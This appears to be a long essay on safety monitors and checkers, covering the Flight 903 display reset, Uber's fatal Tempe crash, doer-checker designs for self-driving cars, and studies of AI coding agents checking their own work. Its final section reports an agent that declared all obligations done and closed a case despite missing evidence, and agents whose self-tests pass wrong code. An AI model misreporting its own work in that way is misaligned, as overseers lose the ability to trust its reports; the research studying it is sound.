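The software on Flight 903 correctly implemented its rule, but the rule's test and the response it triggered were both flawed. The designers wanted to keep pilots from flying by false data. A computer can't directly measure whether data is false, so the software checked whether it was physically plausible. Airliners hardly ever roll at 50 degrees a second, so a reading of 50 usually means a fault, but a stalled airliner can roll that fast. The response was unsafe because it removed the main instruments from pilots who needed them to recover.

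Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Proofs and tests would have shown that this monitor met its specification. Littlewood and Rushby note that a monitored property works better in some situations than in others, so assessors have to find out how often and when it is right.

Designers can study the effects of a reset without predicting how the rule will go wrong. They can trigger the reset in a simulator at the worst possible moment and watch what the pilots do. If the screens go blank in the middle of a stall, the danger is obvious.

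Making the check more independent would not have helped. The rule ran inside the display computers and used the data they displayed, but a separate unit with its own accurate gyroscope would have measured the same fast roll and, using the same rule, blanked the same screens.

### What a needless intervention costs

Littlewood and Rushby have a formula for the total risk of a monitored system, which adds the cost of missed hazards to the cost of needless interventions:

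risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

The values in this table are invented for a monitor that looks for false data on a pilot's displays:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c1 | Cost of a missed hazard | $100 million |
| M1 | Missed hazards per hour caused by parts that the checked system and the monitor share | 10⁻⁹ |
| FA | Dangerous failures of the checked system per hour, apart from those in M1 | 10⁻⁶ |
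| PB1 | Probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a hazard | 10⁻³ |
| c2 | Cost of a needless intervention | Depends on the response |
| M2 | Needless interventions per hour caused by shared parts | 10⁻⁹ |
| FB2 | Needless interventions per hour by the monitor if it has a flaw that can cause them | 10⁻³ |
| PB2 | Probability that the monitor has such a flaw | 10⁻³ |

The first half of the formula is the Sizewell B bound for a continuously running system, with a cost attached. The second half doesn't contain FA, so making the checked system more reliable doesn't reduce needless interventions. A flawed monitor can cause them in any hour of normal operation.

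With these values, missed hazards cost $100 million × (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) = $0.20 per flight hour, compared with about $100 without a monitor. Needless interventions occur about once in a million hours (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³), and their cost depends on the response. If the monitor turns on a warning light, a false alarm takes the pilots a few minutes with a checklist, which costs perhaps $1,000. If the monitor resets the displays, a false alarm could at worst lead to the loss of the aircraft, which costs $100 million.

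| Cost per flight hour | Warning light | Automatic reset | Automatic reset, PB2 reduced to 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed hazards | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Needless interventions | $0.001 | $100.10 | $0.20 |
| Total | about $0.20 | $100.30 | $0.40 |

The monitor with the light removes nearly all of the risk. With the reset, the same monitor is no better than no monitor, because its needless interventions do as much harm as it prevents. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor with a harmful response needs a PB2 of around 10⁻⁶. Alternatively, assessors can show that FB2 is small by running enough tests without a failure. For a monitor whose response does little harm, they consider a PB2 of about 10⁻³ adequate.

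This comparison assumes that pilots respond to the light as reliably as the computer resets itself. If they overlooked the light one time in ten, missed hazards would cost about $10 per hour, which is still a tenth of the cost without a monitor.

None of these figures includes the kind of failure that happened on Flight 903. PB2 is the probability of a flaw relative to the monitored property, and the monitor on Flight 903 had no such flaw. The formula needs another term, c2 multiplied by the rate at which the property itself gives a false alarm. If an A300 really rolls faster than 40 degrees a second once in 10 million flight hours, this term is $100 million × 10⁻⁷ = $10 per hour. That is 25 times the total in the last column, and even a monitor that checked the property perfectly would not reduce it.

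These false alarms are also worse because the roll-rate rule blanks the screens only when the aircraft is already rolling violently. The worst-case figure of $100 million is a much better guide to what these mistakes could cost than it is for resets caused by a programming mistake. Those would happen at random moments, usually in level cruise, where a few seconds without displays would do little harm, so $100 million is much too high for most of them.

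### Why normal limits fail in an emergency

The roll-rate rule is a *brittle rule*, meaning one that works in the situations its designers foresaw but gives a wrong result, or none, in others. Limits based on normal operation are often brittle because a system in an emergency is, almost by definition, outside its normal limits.

A brittle rule can still be right most of the time. Suppose faulty data shows an impossible roll rate once in a million flight hours, while a real loss of control produces the same reading once in 10 million. The rule would then be right in 10 out of 11 resets. But faults are spread over all flight hours, so the chance of one occurring during a particular 34-second loss of control is about 1 in 100 million. Even if violent motion made faults a thousand times more likely, the chance would be 1 in 100,000. Nearly every reset during a loss of control would therefore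 be a mistake.

The problem is unlikely to show up early in service, because such emergencies are rare. Airbus told the NTSB that Flight 903 was the first reported case of a reset during a loss of control.

Simulators may not show how fast a stalled aircraft can roll either. After the accident, engineers fed the recorded roll-control movements into the A300 engineering simulator, which should have been accurate until the wings met the air at an angle of 9 degrees. The simulated aircraft promptly rolled level, but the real one had not. The two began to differ at 7 degrees. The investigators considered ice on the wings and disturbed air as explanations but couldn't prove either. Designers' data on roll rates is therefore least reliable for stalls, where they need it most.

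The same flight also defeated a second mechanism designed around normal flight. At high speed, a large movement of the rudder can overload the tail fin, so the A300 has a device that restricts the rudder more as the aircraft speeds up. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) explains why it fell behind:

- Between 165 and 220 knots, the maximum rudder angle has to fall from 30 to 14.5 degrees, or about 0.28 degrees per knot.
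- The device could change the maximum by only about 0.68 degrees per second. It could therefore keep up with a change in speed of 0.68 / 0.28 = 2.4 knots per second, which is enough for normal flight.
- During the upset, Flight 903 gained 30 knots in 3 seconds, or 10 knots per second.

The rudder went past its limit four times, by about 5 to 8 degrees. Heavy pressure on the pedals probably contributed, since it could further slow or stop the rudder limiter. About five years later, the NTSB and Airbus re-examined the flight data and found that the load on the tail fin had exceeded the aircraft's certification limits. Inspectors then found damage to the fin, which had to be replaced. The display rule had acted when it should not have, and the rudder limiter had done too little when the pilots needed it. Both designs relied on the aircraft changing its motion no faster than it does in normal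 flight.

A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent that manages its servers. A rule that cuts off the agent whenever it issues ten times its usual number of commands may stop a runaway agent on an ordinary day, but it could also stop the agent in the middle of a repair during a large outage.

### Four remedies

The NTSB asked the FAA to require new software that wouldn't reset the displays during a loss of control. Until then, it wanted airlines to tell pilots that the screens could go blank. American explained in its manual that the slash meant a computer failure, but not that a fast roll could cause one.

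In April 2002, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B4–600, B4–600R, and F4–600R* proposed replacing the display computers on 142 US aircraft. The proposal cites an unnamed incident in which all four main displays lost their data for a few seconds during violent manoeuvres. The FAA estimated the cost at $710 per aircraft and proposed giving airlines three years to comply. It later issued the final order, which appears in Avionews' *FAA AD on Airbus Model A300 B4-600, B4-600R, and F4-600R*.

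Designers of a check like this have four main options, and there is a serious objection to each.

A limit of 100 degrees a second would cause fewer needless resets, but it would also let through a false reading of 60. Designers can choose a better property to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver calculates again. If the results differ, something has corrupted the message, however fast the aircraft is rolling. But a checksum won't catch a wrong angle from a broken gyroscope, because the sender will calculate a valid checksum for the wrong number.

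A milder response would leave the data on the screen and add a warning. EASA (2016) describes such a warning, for a discrepancy in indicated airspeed, on the same family of aircraft. However, pilots can miss a warning. Both pilots of Flight 903 believed that the automatic throttle was holding their speed at 210 knots. The only signs that it was off were an amber label on the display and three unlit green bars on a button. The NTSB noted that several other airliners flash a warning or sound an alert until the pilot confirms it. Even if pilots notice a warning, they must still decide during a stall whether to believe the horizon on their screens.

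A cross-check would look for the cause of the strange reading before the computer resets. If two separate gyroscopes both measure 50 degrees a second, the roll is probably real. The stall warning, which had already gone off on Flight 903, would be further evidence. The cross-check addresses the mistake on Flight 903 most directly, but the added condition can also prevent a reset that is needed, much as a condition held back the A340's fuel alarm. Two gyroscopes with the same fault would give matching readings, and the false data would stay on the screen. The extra logic also makes the monitor harder to verify.

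Finally, designers can leave out the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby think that a monitor was probably the wrong design here, because the property it checked was a poor guide to the fault, a needless reset was harmful, and the subsystem probably had no much better property to check. But false data does reach pilots. In 2003 the FAA ordered new inertial reference units, which measure an aircraft's motion and attitude, for certain aircraft of this family after an operator reported that the displays showed an incorrect attitude shortly after takeoff. A pilot who trusts a false horizon in cloud can lose control of a working aircraft. Without a monitor, the designers have to make false data much rarer at its source, for example with a data line that keeps working correctly when one of its parts fails. That is a much larger change than a new limit in the software.

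## Emergency braking in self-driving cars: a fatal crash and a simulation

Designers sometimes delay a check or switch it off because they fear needless interventions, and Uber did both in its self-driving test cars. The cars were Volvo XC90s with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's own automated driving system was in control. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

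### What the car detected

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | None |
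| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between a vehicle driving along the next lane and an unknown object standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still, then riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert to the operator, gradual slowdown planned |

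The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, when the car was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to determine that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles followed their lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

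The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², about three quarters of the car's maximum on that road. Uber's software treated any such case as an emergency and held back the brakes for one second, while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

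After the delay, the software would brake at up to 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from her and moving at 19.3 m/s. It needed 19.3² / (2 × 7) = 27 m to stop, so braking would have reduced the impact speed but not prevented the crash. The software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under the limit in force that night, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

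### The checks that were missing

Volvo's braking system had its own sensors, its own software and authority over the brakes, so it was a good independent check on Uber's. Volvo and Uber said it was turned off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent one.

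Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling near the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

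That left the human operator as the only outside check. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

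People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and then made these changes:

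- Volvo's braking stays on while Uber's system drives. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system has priority.
- The one-second delay is gone, and the car brakes hard even if it can only soften a crash.
- The software keeps an object's past positions when its classification changes, and it allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere.
- Each car carries two people again, and a camera sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

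Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. In its simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both obstacles to keeping Volvo's system on turned out to be solvable engineering problems.

### Doer and checker

Many engineers of self-driving cars use a version of the Simplex design, in which a *doer* drives and a simple, verified *checker* blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has a test for whether safety depends only on the checker. Engineers assume that the doer knows the entire design and uses that knowledge to do as much harm as it can. If it could cause harm despite the checker, safety depends on the doer too, and engineers have to build it to the same standard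 as the checker.

Uber's car fails this test because engaging the doer switched off Volvo's braking. The repaired car also fails, because Volvo's system could stop it from driving into a pedestrian ahead at moderate speed but not from swerving into oncoming traffic. The test is useful here because it shows which dangers only the doer can prevent.

A checker that waits for the doer to stop sending a regular "alive" signal also fails, because a timer can keep sending the signal after most of the driving software has crashed. The A340's alarm failed for the same reason.

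The test assumes the worst about driving software because nobody can list all the ways a learned driver might fail. This may seem too strict, since real driving software isn't designed to hurt anyone. Koopman does accept an argument that a dangerous combination is unlikely if strong evidence supports it, but such evidence is hard to get without a full list of possible failures.

A simple checker needs wide margins, so it may block the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. Letting the doer override the checker in such cases would also fail the test, because a faulty doer could then override it anywhere.

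### A checker that cannot see well enough

Auto GCAS can rely on a terrain map and a navigation system, but a car's checker has to find out what is on the road right now. That usually takes large neural networks, which are exactly what the checker was supposed to avoid. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional checker for a car can't have all three of the properties it needs:

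- It is verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove that it works.
- It is tolerant, meaning it leaves safe driving alone.
- It is sensitive, meaning it prevents crashes across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

Snow makes it hard for a checker to be both simple and accurate. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple checker could ignore nearby reflections unless they make up at least 10% of the total, but it would then miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snow on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could solve this, but it would make the checker harder to verify.

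Their solution is to let the doer do the difficult part and then prove its result. The car may continue only if the doer submits a *certificate*, a set of lidar points showing that the lane is clear. The lidar signs each measurement cryptographically, so the doer can choose which points to submit but can't invent any. The checker then tests three things:

1. Every point is at least a full stopping distance away.
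2. The points reach all the way across the lane, and from the bottom to the top of the area the car will pass through.
3. No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 cm. An obstacle wider and taller than this, and closer than the stopping distance, blocks some of the laser beams. If the doer includes the points on the obstacle, the certificate fails the first test. If the doer leaves them out, the certificate fails the third test because the gap is too large. The doer can safely leave out points on snowflakes because the resulting gaps are small.

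Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker let the car drive through the confetti. When they altered the doer so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the checker rejected the certificate. The checker, which they proved correct by hand, had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the doer's part.

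The certificate does well on Koopman's test, at least for obstacles above the size limit. However, the lidar would also have to sign the time of each scan, or the doer could submit an old one. The certificate does less well on independent information, because the checker has no sensor of its own and a faulty lidar could give both the doer and the checker wrong data.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The checker can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it doesn't detect a pole thinner than the permitted gap. If a bug prevents the doer from producing a valid certificate, the car stops on a clear road. The method also assumes that someone can write down the evidence for the doer's decisions as a logical argument. That may not be possible for an *end-to-end* driver, a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions.

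*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the checker a simpler task. Its safety layer uses its own simple lidar software to detect whether an obstacle exists, without identifying what it is. In Tempe, the car's software kept discarding its record of where the obstacle had been as it switched between classifying it as a vehicle and as a bicycle, a distinction it didn't need to avoid a collision. The safety layer can't make this mistake because it doesn't classify obstacles.

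However, a checker that looks only at what is in the lane now gets little warning of someone about to step into it. The woman in Tempe first entered the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 m away and needed 27 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Because brakes take time to reach full force, such a checker would have acted too late for a full stop. To act earlier, it has to track where objects are heading, which makes it more complicated again.

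### When a better driver makes the car less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulation to show that when a car has an imperfect but useful checker, improving the driver does not always make the car safer. The simulation is an early one and deliberately simple.

The researchers trained one neural network to drive around a simulated town and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was the same for all five versions. It used conventional software and a lidar, a sensor the driving network lacked, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and it braked when one was too close. The tests covered 150 trips at 4 levels of traffic, with 4 random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios.

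Each driver first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drive and switched on the monitor's brakes for the last two seconds before each crash. They measured the monitor's coverage by checking which crashes it would have prevented.

With twice the normal number of vehicles on the road, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
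| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The last column is the driver's crash rate multiplied by the share of crashes that the monitor misses. For stage 2 this is 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.17, and for stage 5 it is 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20. Without the monitor, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often.

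Over 100 km, the stage 2 driver would cause 69 crashes, of which the monitor prevents 52 and misses 17. The stage 5 driver would cause 51, of which the monitor prevents 31 and misses 20. So the extra training removed 21 crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway and added 3 that it misses.

The 18% difference could partly be chance, since each traffic level had only 600 scenarios. But the crash rate with the monitor also rose from stage 2 to stage 5 at the other three levels, by 4% to 14%. However, stage 2 is the least favourable comparison for the final driver. With the monitor on, stage 5 was safer than stages 1, 3 and 4 at every traffic level, so a developer who trained straight through from stage 1 to stage 5 would have seen a clear improvement.

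The simulated car was also far from a finished product. Even the best driver crashed every two to four kilometres without the monitor. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, which at ten steps a second is one every 10 to 25 seconds. Passengers would not accept this, and on a real road some of those alarms would cause rear-end crashes, but in the simulation the monitor could only prevent crashes. Terrosi and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the effect is common or rare in real cars, but the results are enough to show that a safety argument can't just assume the effect is absent.

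### Coverage belongs to the pair

A monitor's coverage depends partly on the driver, because the monitor handles some kinds of danger better than others and the driver determines how often each kind comes up. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into stopped cars and 30% of crashes with pedestrians who step out from the side. Its coverage is nearly 90% with a driver whose crashes would mostly be into stopped cars. If the driver learns to avoid stopped cars, the same monitor's coverage falls toward 30%.

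A fall in coverage isn't harmful in itself. If the extra training in the simulation had removed the 21 preventable crashes and added none, the driver would have caused 48 crashes over 100 km and the monitor would still have missed 17. Coverage would have dropped from 75% to 65%, though the car was as safe as before. The car gets worse only if the driver creates more situations that the monitor can't handle. Developers should therefore track the number of crashes that neither system prevents, rather than coverage or the driver's record.

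The simple second system at Sizewell B avoids this problem to the extent that its design is perfect, because a perfect check works whatever the first system does. A car's monitor will be far from perfect as long as perception is hard, so its benefit depends on which weaknesses the driving system has.

A developer who wants to reduce testing therefore can't rely on measuring the monitor's coverage once, measuring each new driver by itself and multiplying. With the coverage measured at stage 2, this method would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the stage 5 driver with the monitor, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver.

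Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer people than human drivers do, and any change to the code invalidates the evidence. Nobody can drive that far again for each software update, so most joint tests have to take place in simulation. Developers can learn more from these tests by counting each kind of danger separately. If no kind has become more frequent, and the monitor handles each kind as well as before, the new driving software hasn't made the car less safe.

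If developers trained the driver on the monitor's alerts, the driver might become safer, but it would learn most about the dangers that the monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues suggest testing whether this would reduce coverage even more.

### Learned drivers in production cars

Carmakers now sell cars with this kind of pairing. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, for example, uses driving software from the chipmaker Nvidia. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, Nvidia's head of automotive, writes that the software runs an end-to-end AI system in parallel with a "classical safety stack", conventional software that keeps the car within safe limits. The pairing is meant to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

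The classical software's independence depends largely on what puts it in charge. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns control to the simpler system when the car isn't very confident. His brief description fits two designs. If that confidence comes from the AI driver, the trigger is a self-assessed check, and the simpler system may not take over when the AI driver is confidently wrong. If the evaluator instead judges the planned path from separate sensor data, it is much closer to an independent checker.

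The CLA earned the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme. Euro NCAP tests the complete car, including its automatic emergency braking, so the result covers the systems working together. But the score also includes how well the car protects people in a crash, and it applies only to the software the car had when it was tested. Huang said that Nvidia would continuously update the car with new versions of Alpamayo, its family of AI driving models. Each new version could change which dangers the classical software has to handle.

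For now, the driver is another check on the CLA. Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* (2026) describes the system as Level 2+, which means the driver must stay attentive at all times. The operator in Tempe had the same role, with the same risk that attention fades as the system improves.

On 16 October 2026, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership to include Level 4 limousines, which drive themselves under set conditions with nobody expected to take over. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that these would also have a parallel safety system, but that the companies named no models or dates. Volvo and Volkswagen's van division are building on Nvidia's platform too, but *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter) notes that none of these European projects is yet a full commercial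 service on public roads. In a Level 4 car, the parallel system would also have to handle the dangers that an attentive driver catches today.

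## AI agents that check their own work

An AI agent that writes software or manages a server often has no second system or person checking its work. It can check its own work by running the program it has just written, reading the file it has changed or reviewing its plan. These checks are self-assessed, because the agent chooses what to test and interprets the results. This is harder than the hardware self-testing at Sizewell B, because the agent has to find mistakes in the work itself, not just broken parts.

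In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning and often do worse after trying. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) summarize this research in *Position* and add that apparent gains depended on outside feedback and disappeared without it. Today's agents get plenty of outside feedback because they can run commands and read the results, so the older finding doesn't establish how well they check their own work.

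### What a clean result is worth

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten agents that work on the command line, where they type commands and read text output. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. For every attempt, the study went through four steps:

1. Three language models read the record and located the command after which the agent first had a complete solution.
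2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and graded the result with the benchmark's official test. The agent never saw this grade.
3. The language models classified the outcome of the agent's own first check of that solution as an error, no error or nothing usable.
4. The official test also graded the agent's final solution.

In one task, an agent had to complete an unfinished mathematical proof. It ran its first complete version through a proof checker, which rejected one line. The agent then rewrote that line and passed the official test.

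The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although nothing in their instructions told them to. On average, 32% of the first solutions were right. The checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions and found no fault with 90% of the right ones. For 100 solutions, this works out as follows (the few checks without a usable result don't change the picture):

| | Agent reports an error | Agent reports no error | Total |
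| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution is wrong | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| Solution is right | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

When an agent reported an error, it was right in 42 of 45 cases, or 93%. When it reported no error, the solution was right in only 29 of 55 cases, or about 53% (52% averaged over the ten agents). An error report is therefore a good sign that something is wrong, but a report of no error is a poor sign that the work can go ahead, because the checks rarely objected to good work but missed 39% of bad work.

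Both figures also depend on how many solutions are right to begin with. The easiest way to see this is with odds. Before the check, there are 32 right solutions for every 68 wrong ones, so the odds that a solution is right are 0.47. A right solution gets a clean result 90% of the time and a wrong one 39% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.39 = 2.3, to about 1.1, which corresponds to 52%. An alarm multiplies the odds that the solution is wrong by about 6.3. If these two multipliers stay fixed, the same check gives very different results for different agents:

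| Solutions right before the check | Right after a clean result | Wrong after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 32% | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 98% | 25% |

In the last row, an agent that never checked anything and always reported success would be right 95% of the time, so the high accuracy of a clean result there is weak evidence that the checking works. Most alarms in that row are false, for the same reason that the drug pump's limiter mostly tripped on harmless rate changes.

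The agents in the study broadly follow this pattern. The weakest, Qwen3.5-9B, got 12% of its first solutions right, and 30% of those it cleared were right. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 49% and 67%.

But the multipliers aren't fixed, because better agents caught a smaller share of their own errors. The four agents with the most accurate first solutions caught 49% to 58% of their errors, while the other six caught 63% to 72%. A better agent probably avoids the obvious mistakes and is left with the subtle ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where three models all found errors more easily in the weakest model's answers than in those of the two stronger models. The last two rows of the table therefore probably overstate how reliable clean results are.

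The measurements have some error. When people reviewed 20 of the records, each of the three language models agreed with the corrected labels in only 77% to 87% of cases. The study took a majority vote to reduce such mistakes, and the grades came from the official test, so I doubt that labelling errors explain a gap as large as 93% to 52%.

The checks can be even less informative in longer projects. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Overall, 50.4% of the stages were right, compared with 52.7% of those where the agent's last test passed, so a pass multiplied the odds of being right by only 1.1. A failed last test was also a weak sign of error, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on one were right.

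Timing is one likely reason for the difference. Luo and colleagues classified the first check of a new solution, when the agent could still act on an error. An agent that stops work after a failed test has often decided, sometimes correctly, that the failure doesn't matter.

Missed errors also accumulate. Agents got a stage's new behaviour working 70% of the time when the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, but only 23% of the time when it had failed. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never detected the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5, which did best, got 84% of first stages right but completed only 49% of the features, even though features averaged fewer than four stages.

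### Why agents miss their own errors

Suppose a shop asks an agent to give registered customers a discount on orders over $100. The agent overlooks the word "registered" and gives the discount to everyone. It then tests its program with an order of $120, which gets the discount, and one of $80, which doesn't. Both tests pass, but the agent never tests an order from an unregistered customer, because registration makes no difference in its reading of the task.

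When an agent misinterprets a task and writes both the program and its test from that interpretation, the two agree with each other and are both wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure like the ones Knight and Leveson studied between programs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanations.

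Errors like the shop's discount are common. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined false statements that coding agents made while working. When agents got a requirement wrong, two thirds of the time they had understood it but applied it to too many or too few cases. *TDD-Agent* (2026) evaluated a system that writes its own tests, then revises both the tests and the code until the code passes. Most of its failed programs passed all of the system's own tests and failed only the hidden ones.

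Running the agent again doesn't help much if it misreads the task in the same way each time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix each of 50 software bugs five times. For almost every bug, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed. On 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted five fixes, all of them wrong. Its wrong fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs, but that comparison proves little, since any two fixes for one bug will share some code. A company that ran GPT-5 five times and trusted the fix if the attempts agreed would often have accepted a wrong one.

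Mehta also tried two instructions that should have helped GPT-5, but neither meaningfully changed how often it fixed the bug. It succeeded in 44.4% of runs with neither instruction, 46.0% when asked to state its understanding of the bug first, and 44.0% when asked to write a failing test first. If the agent misunderstands the bug, its statement and its test will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

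The proof in the command-line study went better because the proof checker applies the rules of logic to whatever the agent gives it, regardless of how the agent read the task. The agent still decided to run the checker and interpreted the result, but the result came from outside the agent. An agent's check is therefore probably most useful where a compiler or similar program can supply the standard, and least useful where the agent has to work out what the user wanted.

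### Are models lenient toward their own work?

A second explanation is that models tend to give higher marks to answers from their own model family, and may give their own answers even higher marks.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias on a task with objectively correct answers. Twelve models judged whether code would pass specific tests, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the actual results. Eight of the 12 were clearly more likely to judge failing code as passing if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. That ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and hardly ever made the mistake with other models' code.

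Results like these could arise without a model preferring its own work, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again when it judges the code. *Verification Mirage* (2026) has some evidence on this from questions about medical images. The models accepted their own answers more readily than those of other models, but the difference was larger on average for wrong answers than for right ones. A simple preference for their own answers should have affected right and wrong answers about equally.

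Other studies suggest that favouritism is fairly small:

- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments on self-preference. On average, it attributes 89.6% of the measured effect to judges that were simply unsure which answer was better.
- Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed about 22,000 choices between a text by a person and a text by a model. The judging models liked model-written text in general, but they chose their own only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. Žatuchin sums up the research since 2024 as showing an effect that is real but small and uneven, and mostly a matter of style.
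- *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) asked whether a model is less willing to accept a correct fix to its own draft than a fresh model would be, and found little sign of it.

I think the shared misreading is the more important cause and the harder one to remove. A developer can deal with favouritism by hiding who wrote the work, but a fresh copy of the same model can still misread the task in the same way. A different model may read it differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by models of other families, although different families also share many errors.

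### Accepting a claim without evidence

An agent can also know exactly what a task requires and still declare it finished too early. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes an agent, running on the small language model Phi-4, that had to complete the steps for approving a new supplier. Before it started, it reviewed its own plan using a checklist with instructions to include every obligation once and to name evidence that someone could check independently.

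The review worked in all three runs, and the agent's plan listed exactly the six obligations that applied. The agent then carried out the plan and reported all six as done, although the required evidence was missing for one of them, a data-protection agreement with the supplier. Each time, the agent accepted its own report and closed the case.

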